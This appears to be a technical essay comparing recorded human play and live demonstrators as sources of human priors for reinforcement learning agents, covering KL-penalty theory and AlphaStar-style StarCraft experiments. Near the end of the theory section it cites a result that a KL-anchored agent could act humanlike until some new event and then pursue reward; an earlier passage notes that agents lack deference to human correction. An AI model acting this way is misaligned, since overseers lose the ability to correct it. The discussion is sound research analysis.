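# Live Demonstrators or Recorded Human Play: Two Sources of Human Priors for Reinforcement Learning Agents

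## Two ways to give an agent human priors

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for some of what it does, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. This process requires no human data, so an agent can start from random behaviour and become a strong player of a game without ever seeing a person play it. However, the agent may not learn to act as a person would, and learning this way can be too slow to be practical. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to give agents a human prior, which is a tendency to act as people do that the agent gets from human behaviour rather than from its reward.

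One way, the recorded-play route, is to train the agent on stored human behaviour before reinforcement learning begins. The survey *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents* (Hillier, Tan and Jiang, 2024) gives the example of AlphaStar, a StarCraft II agent that first learned to imitate human games. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) did something similar for Minecraft with videos from the internet. In the live-demonstrator route, also called in-context social learning, researchers train the agent without human data to watch and copy others in its environment. A person can then show it what to do while it is acting. The best-known agent of this kind is Google DeepMind's MEDAL-ADR, named after the initials of its training ingredients.

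Most of what researchers know about learning from live demonstrators comes from agents copying bots. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) trained MEDAL-ADR alongside hard-coded bots, and the agent encountered human behaviour only at test, as recordings. A team member who knew the right answer played each test task alone, and the team replayed those movements next to the agent with collisions switched off so that the agent could not get in the way. They say that measuring with real people throughout training was infeasible at the scale they needed. Hillier and colleagues describe the demonstrations as performed by humans, which is true of the test recordings but not of the training.

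### An agent, some spheres and an unknown order

Bhoopchand and colleagues designed a simple task that serves as an example throughout. An agent moves about a three-dimensional world containing several coloured spheres and must visit them in a particular cyclic order, which it is not told. It gets +1 for the first sphere it enters and for each correct sphere after that, −1 for each wrong one, and nothing for going back into the sphere it has just left. The order works in both directions, so if red, blue, green, yellow is correct, the reverse is too. With n spheres, the chance of picking a correct order at random is 2/(n−1)!, which is one in three for four spheres, one in twelve for five and one in sixty for six. Each run, called an episode, lasts 1,800 time steps, and the next one has new positions and a new order.

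The agent's policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each situation s. In all the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. Reinforcement learning changes the weights to raise the expected total of future rewards, usually discounting later ones. The sphere agent's discount factor was 0.99387 per step, according to *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2022), the preprint of the same work. At that rate, a point 163 steps away counts for a little over a third of a point now.

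This suggests why agents can learn poorly from reward alone. An agent that hasn't yet learned that there is an order mostly experiences spheres as things that sometimes make it lose a point, and the agent that Bhoopchand and colleagues trained without a demonstrator learned to avoid spheres altogether.

In games with opponents or partners, reinforcement learning agents often train by self-play, in which the other players are copies or earlier versions of the agent. The sphere task has no opponent, but it would have one if two agents raced for the same spheres. Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022), in *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*, report that self-play methods with neural networks perform well in practice, although they lack the guarantees of their textbook versions. Self-play gives an agent unlimited practice against opponents that improve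 as it does, but no information about people. Its successes are one reason for the claim that agents will outgrow human data.

### Recorded play puts the prior in the weights

Suppose a team has thousands of recordings of people playing the sphere game. The standard way to use them is behavioural cloning, which is supervised training to predict the action that a human took in a given situation. In the notation of Baker and colleagues, training minimises the sum over time of −log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ), where aₜ is the action at time t and o₁ to oₜ are the observations up to that moment. If the policy gave the human's actual keypress a probability of 0.9, the cost for that step is about 0.1. If it gave the keypress 0.01, the cost is 4.6. (Online video shows the screen and not the keys, so Baker and colleagues first had to train a separate model to infer the keypresses.)

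Recorded play can supply habits and general knowledge in the sphere game. A clone of the players would walk towards spheres, go round obstacles and perhaps try a different sphere after losing a point. But the recordings cannot contain the order for the next episode, because the game draws a new one each time.

Reinforcement learning then continues from the cloned policy, updating the same weights that store the human habits. A network trained on something new can lose skills it learned earlier, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Baker and colleagues point out that this is a particular problem for a human prior because the agent can lose a skill before it reaches the stage where that skill would bring reward. Their model was trained on recordings of people smelting ore in furnaces, but it might forget how to smelt before it had the furnace and ore it needed for the skill to be useful.

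The usual remedy is a KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler. Researchers keep a frozen copy of the human-trained policy and add a training cost that grows as the new policy's action probabilities move away from the copy's. In one common form the agent maximises

expected reward − β · KL(π_human ‖ π), where KL(π_human ‖ π) = Σ π_human(a | s) · log [π_human(a | s) / π(a | s)],

summed over the possible actions and averaged over situations. Say the human-trained policy turns left at a certain rock 80% of the time and right 20%. If reinforcement learning moves the agent to an even split, the penalty there is 0.19 before the weighting β. If it reverses the proportions, the penalty is 0.83. If they are identical it is zero. A large β keeps the agent close to an imitator, while with β at zero the training contains nothing that protects the prior.

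The algorithm behind the sphere agent also contains a KL term, but that term compares the policy with its own previous version. It stops the policy from changing too fast but doesn't keep it close to human behavior.

### A demonstrator puts it in working memory

The sphere agent has a recurrent network, which carries information from one time step to the next and so gives the agent a working memory. Its weights are fixed after training. If a demonstrator then walks from red to blue to green to yellow, the agent follows, and it can continue the same circuit after the demonstrator disappears. This change in behaviour, which comes from the agent's memory while its weights stay fixed, is called in-context learning. The term also covers a language model picking up a pattern from examples in its prompt.

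Here the weights instead hold a general skill of noticing another figure, following it and remembering where it went. The agent's memory holds the particular order, and the program clears that memory when the episode ends.

Set side by side, the two policies look like this:

- recorded play: π(a | s), with weights that training on a stored dataset of human behaviour has shaped;
- live demonstrator: π(a | s, d), where d is the demonstration that the agent has seen in the current episode.

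Changing what people contribute to the recorded-play policy requires changing the dataset and training again. For the other policy, changing d is enough, and the behaviour can change within a minute. Bhoopchand and colleagues make much the same distinction between their agent and ordinary imitation learning, in which the training itself passes on the knowledge.

The notation simplifies two things. First, s stands for the agent's past observations as well as its present one, because the Minecraft model also conditions on past frames. Both routes can therefore involve memory, and they differ in whether the agent's observations include someone else's demonstration. Second, d is not a separate, labelled input. The sphere agent detects the demonstrator only as another object in its distance sensor readings, and it has to work out which of its own movements would reproduce the demonstrator's path.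 Psychologists call this difficulty the correspondence problem.

"Recorded" and "live" therefore describe where human behaviour enters the process, not its medium. The human in the sphere tests was a recording, but it belongs to the live-demonstrator route because the agent met it inside the episode, with its weights already fixed. This distinction blurs under the broader definition of social learning that Hillier and colleagues adopt, which includes learning from the products of other individuals as well as from watching them, and so covers behavioural cloning too. The routes can also be combined, as when a language model trains on a vast store of human text and then takes demonstrations in its prompt.

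### Helping, lasting and steering

Discussions of human priors often conflate three questions: whether the prior helps the agent learn, whether it persists after long training, and whether people can still use it to direct the agent. Each needs its own measurement. To measure help, researchers can train agents with and without the prior and compare how fast they learn and how far they get. To measure persistence, they can check how much of the agent's behaviour is still humanlike after much reinforcement learning, especially where the reward does not require it. Steerability, the extent to which people can change what a trained agent does without retraining it, can only be measured by having someone try to direct the agent.

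The answers can differ even within a single project. Baker and colleagues found that starting from a model trained on human play made a hard task learnable, that progress stalled without a KL penalty, and that nobody could ask the basic model to do a specific task.

This can happen in the sphere game. Suppose the people in the recordings nearly always went clockwise. Since both directions earn the same reward, an agent cloned from them might go clockwise forever. Its prior would be durable, but useless to a person who wanted the agent to go anticlockwise, because the policy has no input for that request. With an agent that copies demonstrators, the person can make the request by walking anticlockwise. This agent is more steerable, even though it may have no human habits of its own and may never have been trained on human data.

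An agent that copies can show persistence in two ways. It can keep its tendency to copy through further reinforcement learning, and it can remember a demonstration in the minutes after the demonstrator leaves. An agent could do the second well and still ignore demonstrators entirely after another month of training.

Steerability is also different from deference, which is a disposition to let a human's choice or correction override the agent's own judgement. The sphere agent follows because following earned reward during training, and that training gave it no reason to follow a person when it has found a behavior that earns more.

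### What each route costs

Recorded play is expensive to collect but cheap to reuse. Baker and colleagues paid contractors $20 an hour to play Minecraft, and their published results used about 4,500 hours of this play, which cost around $90,000. They estimate that about $2,000 worth would have been enough for most of the results, because most of the human behaviour came from some 70,000 hours of free online video. At contractor rates, that video would have cost $1.4 million. Training a network to imitate the recorded behaviour took about nine days on 720 graphics processors. The reinforcement learning then ran for about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, or more than 200,000 hours of play, without anyone having to attend, because a frozen network supplied the human prior throughout.

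A learner that copies needs a competent demonstrator available throughout training. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports that the main training run took over 300 hours at about four million steps an hour, which works out to roughly 670,000 episodes spread over 192 parallel simulations. Staffing every simulation with a person for 300 hours would take 57,600 hours of work and cost about $1.15 million at the rate Baker and colleagues paid. This estimate is crude, and the tasks differ too much for a fair comparison of totals, but it shows why the demonstrators were bots.

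After training, however, live demonstration is the easier way to teach new behavior. The sphere agent can learn a new order from one demonstration of 900 steps, half an episode, whereas a cloned policy needs new data and another round of training. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest that a kitchen robot could adapt to a new chef in this way, without sending recordings of the household to a central server, but they did not test this on a robot.

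The saving depends on having a good demonstrator. A bot that visits spheres in a known order is easy to write, but the preprint acknowledges that a hand-written demonstrator is usually not available for harder domains. It suggests letting each generation of agents demonstrate for the next. That would remove the need for hand-written bots, but a lineage of agents that begins without people contains no human behaviour until a person demonstrates.

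## What theory predicts about priors under long reinforcement learning

A human prior that helps an agent early in training may disappear by the end. How much of it should survive is partly a mathematical question, with an exact answer in simple cases. For recorded play, the answer depends on how much reward the agent loses by following the human habit and how heavily training penalises departures from it. For live demonstration, it depends on whether the agent still earns more reward by watching the demonstrator than by acting alone.

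### Recorded play with a KL penalty

Take a single situation in which the agent chooses one action a and receives a reward r(a). Let π_h(a) be the probability that the human-trained policy gives that action. The agent sets its own probabilities π(a) to maximise

Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) log [π(a) / π_h(a)],

with the probabilities adding up to one. The second sum is KL(π ‖ π_human), which reverses the order of the two policies in the penalty shown earlier. Most theoretical work uses this version because its solution is simple. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Add a term λ(Σ π(a) − 1) to enforce the constraint, differentiate with respect to each π(a) and set the result to zero:

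r(a) − β (log [π(a) / π_h(a)] + 1) + λ = 0.

Rearranging gives log π(a) = log π_h(a) + r(a)/β plus a constant that is the same for every action, and therefore

π(a) ∝ π_h(a) · exp(r(a)/β).

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as a Bayesian update. The human-trained policy is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and a smaller penalty coefficient β gives the evidence more weight.

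Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and action B 10%, and B pays 1 more than A. At β = 1, B has a weight of 0.1 × e, or about 0.27, against 0.9 for A, so its probability is 0.27/1.17, or about 0.23. The other version of the penalty has a different solution, which GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give as π(a) = β π_h(a) / (Λ − r(a)), where Λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. For the same example, the two versions give these probabilities of B:

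| β | Penalty KL(π ‖ π_human) | Penalty KL(π_human ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.91 |

At β = 0.1, the human favourite, A, keeps 9% of the probability under one penalty and 0.04% under the other. The choice of penalty can therefore make a large difference to how much of the human prior persists, even though both penalties are called KL.

If A and B earn the same reward, the reward term cancels and the 0.9/0.1 split remains at any β above zero. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this holds for both versions. The prior therefore persists where rewards are equal, although it gives way where another action earns more. Neither solution depends on the number of training steps, so with a fixed β and a frozen human-trained policy, an agent that has reached the optimum should behave no less like a human after another year of training.

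However, the rewards have to be very nearly equal. Under the first penalty, B overtakes A once its reward advantage exceeds β × log 9. That threshold is 0.22 at β = 0.1 but only 0.0022 at β = 0.001, a setting that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common. A clockwise habit in the sphere game meets the equal-reward condition exactly, so it should last. A human habit of pausing does not meet it, because at the sphere agent's discount rate, a ten-step pause takes about 6% off the value of everything that comes after it.

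As the pause shows, a task with many steps needs a broader measure than the immediate reward. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) uses Q(s, a), the reward for action a in situation s plus the expected value of what follows, with future penalties already subtracted. The solution has the same form as before, with Q(s, a) in place of r(a). Two actions count as equal only if everything they lead to is equal as well.

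### Recorded play without the penalty

Korbak and colleagues point out that when β is zero, the best policy puts all its probability on the actions with the highest reward. In the example, the probability of B rises to 1 and the human preference for A disappears.

The prior can still determine whether the agent finds the reward. If a reward comes only after five particular choices in a row, an agent that makes each with probability 0.9 succeeds in 59% of attempts, while one that makes each with probability 0.1 succeeds once in 100,000. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case in a model of language-model training, where a type of solution that starts with zero probability never appears because training can only strengthen what the agent tries. Without a penalty, then, the prior affects the final policy only through early exploration.

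A KL term that compares the agent with its own previous version, like the one in the sphere agent's algorithm, slows the loss of the prior but doesn't prevent it. In the update Rad and colleagues give for this case, an action's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(η × advantage), where η is the step size and the advantage is the action's reward minus the current average. Each update starts from the result of the last, so the effects multiply. With η = 1, B's probability is 0.23 after one update, 0.94 after five and 0.9996 after ten. These match the figures for β = 1, 0.2 and 0.1, because ten updates at full weight have the same effect as one penalty at a tenth of the weight.

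Ties are harder to predict, since the reward alone doesn't determine how the agent should divide its choices between equally good actions. Suppose actions A and B both earn a reward of 1, a third action C earns nothing, and the human-trained policy chooses them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse ordinary gradient ascent, which changes the policy in small steps that raise expected reward. They find that the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's changes at a rate equal to A's probability times its advantage (its reward minus the average reward), minus the same product for B. The average reward is 0.9, so both advantages are 0.1 and the rate is 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.03. A pulls ahead of B only because the agent was already choosing it more often. Rad and colleagues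 predict the same outcome for a related algorithm, where the correct option that was most likely at the start eventually takes over. The process slows as C disappears, because the advantages of A and B shrink towards zero.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, reach a different conclusion. They prove that, with rewards of 0 or 1 and under idealised conditions, training without a penalty converges to the optimal policy closest in KL to the starting point. In the example, that policy has probabilities of 0.67, 0.33 and 0, which keeps the two-to-one ratio between A and B. The results differ because the two analyses model updates differently. Shenfeld and colleagues model an update as keeping the successful actions in their existing proportions and then fitting the policy to them. Sinha and colleagues follow the gradient through the scores from which the policy computes its probabilities,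 so each action's update is multiplied by its current probability. Neither result establishes what a large network will do.

Chance also affects which habits survive. Training estimates advantages from a limited number of attempts, so the estimates fluctuate. Rad and colleagues compare these fluctuations to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population. In the simplest version of this model, a tied action's probability wanders without a trend until it reaches zero or one, where it stays. A habit of choosing A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1 would then end as always A in about nine runs out of ten, and always B in the rest. This process has a good chance of preserving the most common human habit, but it eliminates the variety in human behaviour.

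### When watching a demonstrator pays

An agent that learns from live demonstrators watches them because watching leads to reward, and reward favours this only while

J_with − J_alone > c.

Here J_with is the agent's expected return when it uses the demonstrator's information, J_alone is its expected return without that information, and c is the return it loses by watching, for example by spending time finding the demonstrator and keeping to the demonstrator's pace.

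In the sphere game, the chance of guessing a correct order with n spheres is 2/(n − 1)!, which falls from 1/3 with four spheres to 1/60 with six. As a rough estimate, the value of a demonstrator should therefore rise steeply with the number of spheres, at least for an agent that can only guess.

An agent that learns from its mistakes needs less help. With four spheres, it only has to discover which sphere lies opposite its starting point in the circuit. Suppose it starts at red and tries blue. If it loses a point, blue is opposite red, which settles the order. If it gains a point, two candidates remain, and the result at the next sphere it enters shows which is correct. An agent that experiments perfectly therefore makes at most one mistake, and two-thirds of one on average. Each mistake lowers the score by about two points, because the agent loses one where it could have gained one.

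Suppose, for illustration, that an agent that knew the order could score 30 points in an episode, and that the demonstrator moves a tenth more slowly, so an agent that follows it throughout scores 27. A beginner that scores nothing alone would gain 27 points by following, but a perfect experimenter, which scores about 28 or more alone, would lose points by following to the end. It might still gain by following for one circuit of four spheres, which would lose it 0.4 of a point but save it 1.3 on average.

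Under this condition, copying lasts as long as the demonstrator knows something that the agent cannot find out more easily on its own. Longer training tends to raise J_alone, while the demonstrator's competence limits J_with, so the gap should close unless the tasks also become harder. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports a training run on an easy four-sphere task in which copying did fade once the agent could experiment for itself.

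This persistence differs from the kind a KL penalty gives. The penalty can preserve a pointless human habit indefinitely if the habit doesn't reduce reward. The condition for watching doesn't preserve the influence of a pointless demonstration, but it can keep the agent watching as long as it keeps getting new tasks that people understand better than it does.

### Why a complete table gives no reason to watch

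The same preprint contains a short argument that agents in a fully observed, tabular setting have no reason to learn from an expert. Fully observed means that the agent observes everything that determines its reward, which in the sphere game would include the correct order. Tabular means that the agent stores a separate value for every combination of situation and action, and that experience in one situation doesn't change the values stored for another.

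The argument also assumes that the expert's behaviour does not affect the reward. An agent would learn to copy only if using the expert's behaviour got it more reward. But whenever the expert is visible, the agent can also see all the facts about the task, and those facts already determine the value of each action. If the agent is at red and can see that blue comes next, going to blue has the same value whether the expert is walking towards blue or green. Including the expert's position would also slow learning. If the expert could stand in 100 places, the table would need 100 times as many entries, and the agent would have to learn each one separately.

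At least one of these assumptions must fail before reward can teach an agent to copy. Two of them fail in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*. The sphere agent cannot see the order, and the expert's path is evidence of it. The agent also uses a neural network, which has to treat similar situations alike. It can therefore learn one general rule that works across thousands of tasks, such as going where the other figure goes.

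The two changes probably don't have equally lasting effects. If the agent can see the order but can't yet read it, following the expert is a useful shortcut only until the agent learns to read it. Hidden information gives the agent a better reason to keep watching the expert, provided that the agent cannot easily uncover it by experiment. The third assumption fails in any game where the expert is an opponent or a partner. The agent then has reason to watch the expert, though not necessarily to copy what the expert does.

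### Where trained networks depart from the theory

The KL-penalised solution sets the probabilities in each situation separately, but a network uses the same weights in every situation, so training it on one task can erase what it learned from another (catastrophic forgetting). This makes the second half of the prediction, that the prior persists where the reward makes no difference, much less secure than the first. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to recognise clothing and to tell whether handwritten digits were odd or even, then trained it further on the digits alone. A curve fitted to the KL divergence between the original and new policies on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much skill with clothing the network lost. They acknowledge that nobody has a mechanistic account of why.

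Imperfect optimisation adds to this. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* proves that a policy's shortfall from the optimal penalised return equals β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy, summed over the situations that the suboptimal policy meets. An agent that has not yet reached a furnace therefore incurs no penalty for forgetting how to use one, unless forgetting also changes its behaviour in situations that it does meet.

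The human-trained policy may be a poor guide. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) examines clones that are too confident in situations far from their training data. For continuous actions, such as how sharply to turn, the penalty includes the squared distance between the agent's average action and the clone's, divided by twice the clone's variance. If the clone's standard deviation falls from 0.1 to 0.01, this term becomes 100 times as large for the same distance. The penalty then pushes the agent strongly toward a prediction that may be wrong, and training can become unstable.

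The opposite problem arises when the clone is properly uncertain. Suppose a person would never take some action, but the clone, lacking evidence, gives it a probability of 1%. An agent that also takes it 1% of the time receives no penalty, although its KL divergence from the person is infinite. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) derive a general result of this kind for an ideal statistical imitator. For every hypothesis about how people behave, the imitator must also consider a slightly more complicated one, in which they behave that way until some new event occurs and then maximise the agent's reward. Data from before the event cannot distinguish the two. The total penalty for a policy that waits for the event and then pursues nearly maximal reward is therefore limited, and the limit depends on how simple the event and the reward are to describe.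 More human data helps only very slowly, by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. Real networks only approximate such an imitator, but the result means we cannot assume that a penalty towards a clone will keep an agent close to people in unfamiliar situations.

For an agent that watches demonstrators, the main omissions are memory and the difficulty of discovering that watching helps. J_with assumes an agent that can already interpret a demonstration and remember it. A beginner can do neither, and may settle for avoiding spheres before it discovers how much reward it would get by following the demonstrator. The sphere agent's training also processed experience in stretches of 800 steps, shorter than a 900-step demonstration. Training could directly adjust what the agent remembered only within such a stretch, so larger worlds and longer circuits make a demonstration harder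 to learn from, even when it is most valuable.

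## StarCraft experiments that remove the human data

In theory, a human prior should last best when training keeps pulling the agent back towards it. DeepMind did this in several ways when it trained AlphaStar, its agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) compared versions of the agent that used different amounts of human data.

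In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and command armies, and each sees only what their own units can see. Each player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units. AlphaStar picks from about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions in a ten-minute game. The basic reward comes only at the end of the game and is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

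Vinyals and colleagues give an example of why trial and error works poorly in StarCraft. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it switches to aircraft, because it can't yet use them well. It would have to construct the right buildings in the right order and then learn to use the aircraft before the switch helped, and it is very unlikely to do all of this by chance.

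### Four uses of human games

AlphaStar first learned by behavioural cloning from 971,000 replays (recorded games) of players in the top 22%, and was then fine-tuned on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. Every agent started reinforcement learning from the resulting network, the supervised policy. Throughout reinforcement learning, a KL penalty discouraged agents from diverging from that policy.

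The team also extracted a summary of the player's strategy, called z, from each replay. It lists the first 20 units and buildings the player made, in order, and records which units, buildings, effects and upgrades appeared during the game. The policy takes z as an input, so in the earlier notation it is π(a | s, z). During reinforcement learning, the team drew a z at random from human games and sometimes rewarded the main agents for following it. For the build order, the reward depended on the edit distance, the fewest additions, removals and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other. If the person made a worker, a worker and a barracks, and the agent made a worker, a barracks and a barracks, the distance is 1. For the rest of z, the reward depended on how many entries differed between the agent's record and the human's. Each of these rewards was active with a probability of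 25%.

The KL penalty affects every choice, whereas z concerns the plan for a whole game. While the reward for following z is active, an opening that loses slightly more often can become the best choice, so the agent keeps practising openings it would otherwise have dropped.

The last use of the human data is in training the agent's opponents. An agent that trains only against itself can cycle through the same strategies, like a player who switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. AlphaStar therefore trained in a league. Its main agents learned to beat everyone, including saved copies of earlier agents, while other agents, called exploiters, searched for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. When the program saved a copy of an exploiter that targeted the main agents, it always reset that exploiter to the supervised policy. For exploiters that targeted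 the league, it did so with a probability of 25%. Main agents never reset, but they kept facing opponents that had restarted from human play, however far their own play had moved from it.

### What each use added

Vinyals and colleagues rated five versions by Elo, which measures playing strength from game results. A bot that never acts has a rating of zero on their scale.

| Version | Test Elo |
|---|---|
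| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Supervised policy alone | 936 |
| Supervised policy, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the KL penalty and z | 1,540 |

On this scale, the easiest bot that comes with the game is rated 418, and the much harder Elite bot is rated 603. The agent without human data was therefore rated below the easiest bot, while the clone was rated well above the Elite bot before any reinforcement learning.

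Reinforcement learning added little when the agent only started from human play. That agent gained 84 points over the supervised policy, which means winning about 58% of games against it by the approximate formula that Vinyals and colleagues give. Adding the KL penalty brought another 380 points, which means winning about 83% of games against the version without it, and adding z brought a further 140. Of the 604 points that the full version gained over the supervised policy, 86% appeared only when human data stayed in the training after the start.

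*AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's own account of the project, explains that the supervised policy can already play many strategies, but some are easier to improve than others. Plain reinforcement learning concentrates on the easier ones, and the others then look even worse because the agent has stopped practising them. On this account, the KL penalty and z work by keeping human strategies in use long enough for the agent to become good at them. This is plausible, but the ratings would look the same if the penalty mainly prevented catastrophic forgetting or made training more stable.

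Vinyals and colleagues added z to a version that already had the KL penalty, and did not report a version with z alone. The 140 points are therefore what z adds on top of the penalty, and z might have added far more without the penalty.

The experiments were also much smaller than the real training run. They used one map, one match-up (Protoss against Protoss) and only main agents, so they did not test the resets. In a separate comparison, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,824. But that comparison was between leagues with and without exploiters, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from resetting them to human play.

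Each experiment lasted at most 10¹⁰ steps. Vinyals and colleagues report that the full system processed about 50,000 steps per second for each agent over 44 days, or about 190 billion steps. The comparison therefore covers around a twentieth of the full training, or a little over two days at that speed. Human data clearly made a very large difference over that period. The experiments don't show whether the agent without it would have caught up later, or whether a penalty that helped early in training would eventually have held the agent back.

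The test opponents had started from the supervised policy, and some had trained to follow particular human strategies. This may have favoured the versions trained with human data, although a rating below the easiest bot's still suggests a weak agent.

### Results against people

AlphaStar also played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service, against people who had agreed to take part. Battle.net's own rating, MMR, is not comparable with the test Elo. The supervised agents averaged 3,699 MMR, above 84% of ranked players. After 44 days of league training, the final agents reached 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg, above 99.8% of ranked players.

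The average gain was about 2,350 points. The anchors evidently did not limit AlphaStar to the level of the people it had copied, even after long training. However, the team entered no version without the anchors, so these ratings can't be used to determine which use of human data mattered most by the end.

### A league that narrowed within days

In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) at Tencent tried to reproduce the method with far less computing power. They trained a Zerg agent on one map, starting from 309,571 replays, in a league that processed data at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed. Their objective followed AlphaStar's, with a KL penalty towards the supervised policy and rewards for following z. The agent got stronger, but its range of strategies shrank. In several repetitions, the main agent settled within a few days on either an early Zergling rush or an early Roach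 push. The rest of the league also used few kinds of unit.

This limits what we can conclude from AlphaStar's ablation. Anchors similar to those that raised its rating did not preserve the variety of human play here. They may well have preserved some of its content, since people use both of these attacks. This outcome is consistent with the theory if the two attacks earned enough extra reward. Han and colleagues suspect that their agents did not explore enough, and they partly blame the resets. At their training speed, an exploiter would have needed more than ten days to train for as long as AlphaStar's exploiters did between resets. With shorter periods between resets, exploiters that restarted from human play could hardly catch up with the main agent, so they put little pressure on it.

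Han and colleagues made three changes. They fine-tuned six copies of the supervised policy on replays that featured a particular unit or strategy, such as flying Mutalisks or an early attack with workers. Some exploiters started from these copies, with a stronger penalty for moving away from them. Exploiters could also continue from an earlier exploiter that was slightly weaker than the main agent, instead of always restarting from the supervised policy.

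They then wrote a few rules for situations the agent would rarely discover by itself. One rule was to put up certain buildings after seeing an enemy aircraft. An additional loss term in training pushed the main agent to follow the rules.

Lastly, after 42 of the 57 days of training, they added a KL penalty that kept the main agent close to its own saved version from the previous training period of about 12 hours. The penalty applied to the first four minutes of each game. Their supervised policy was weaker than AlphaStar's, and they argue that keeping the main agent close to it held back improvement. Unlike a penalty towards the supervised policy, the new penalty only slows the loss of a human prior. The agents improved noticeably faster after the change, but the published objective still includes the penalty towards the supervised policy, so the experiment does not show how much that penalty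 was holding them back.

In week-long comparisons, the changes to the exploiters produced a wider range of units in the league and a stronger main agent. The final agent won all 24 games against two players ranked Master, and 11 of 12 against two ranked Grandmaster. Everyone played Zerg, which was not the usual race of either Master player. When Han and colleagues varied the agent's opponents, it varied its army, for instance by making many Hydralisks against Mutalisks. The changes therefore restored some of the lost variety, but they required extra human data and hand-written rules.

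### Smaller experiments since then

None of the later studies found for this report repeats AlphaStar's five-way comparison at a similar scale, but one small project varied how the agent stayed close to human play. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) trained a network to imitate about 18,000 replays, then continued training it against the game's own bots. One version alternated reinforcement learning with more supervised training on replays and had no KL penalty, while two others had the penalty.

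Against Medium bots, the version without the KL penalty won 50% of 300 games, the versions with it won 56% and 64%, and the clone won 20%. Against Hard bots the order was reversed. The version without the penalty won 44 of 300 games, and the others won 28 and 12. The version without the penalty was also the least stable in training and found the most unusual strategy, sending early waves of about ten basic infantry units. This fits the idea that a KL penalty makes training steadier and keeps play closer to human play, but the evidence is weak. That version trained only against an Easy Zerg bot, while the others faced a mixture of Easy and Medium bots, and a rush that defeats a scripted bot might fail against a person.

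The two versions with the penalty differed in which memory the supervised policy used. Calculating the penalty requires working out what that policy would do in the current situation, which depends on its memory. One version gave it the new agent's memory, which changed as training went on. The better version ran the supervised policy alongside the agent, so that it built up its own memory of the game. The difference matters for any agent with memory, because a frozen policy can be a poor guide to human behaviour if it receives a memory that it would never have formed itself.

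Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) complain in *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* that AlphaStar relies so heavily on human data that it is likely to imitate people instead of exploring new strategies. They do not test this with their small re-implementation, whose final performance they describe as not ideal. The strong form of their complaint is hard to reconcile with AlphaStar's 2,350-point gain on Battle.net, since an agent that only imitated its training data should not have gained that much.

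More recently, *Two-Bridge* (2026) trained agents from scratch on small StarCraft II maps without demonstrations. Performance stayed low in most versions of the task, although the agents learned more when a navigation goal was close. The runs lasted ten million steps, a thousandth of the length of AlphaStar's ablations, and included no comparison with human data. They confirm that the game is hard to learn from reward with modest resources, but they do not show how an agent without human data would do after a very long run.

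### Style and direction

An Elo rating is based on match results, so an agent could gain 600 points while becoming either more or less like a human player. To measure how much of the human prior persists, researchers could check how well the supervised policy still predicts the agent's choices at different stages of training. The published evidence on AlphaStar's style is much less precise than such a test would be.

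AlphaStar's interface let it select units across the map more flexibly than a person can, but it did not seem to take advantage of this. Vinyals and colleagues attribute this habit to the human prior, though they did not test the explanation. Diego Schwimer, a professional player quoted by DeepMind, found the agent's style "entirely its own", and another professional, Grzegorz Komincz, also thought it had developed strategies different from those of human players. These impressions could all be right. Training may preserve a human way of selecting units because it does little harm, while replacing human strategies that lose games.

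Han and colleagues also examined AlphaStar's games against people. When both sides played Zerg, the agent's only fighting or support units were Zerglings, Roaches, Ravagers and Queens, although the supervised policy had been able to build every unit in the game. Han and colleagues caution that the figures may partly reflect AlphaStar's training conditions, but they suggest that the agent had lost much of the supervised policy's variety in this match-up.

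Even staying close to the clone would not guarantee human-like play in unfamiliar situations, and StarCraft has many of them. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a later project on learning from StarCraft replays alone, had access to millions of human games but considers it almost impossible for them to cover most combinations of situation and action.

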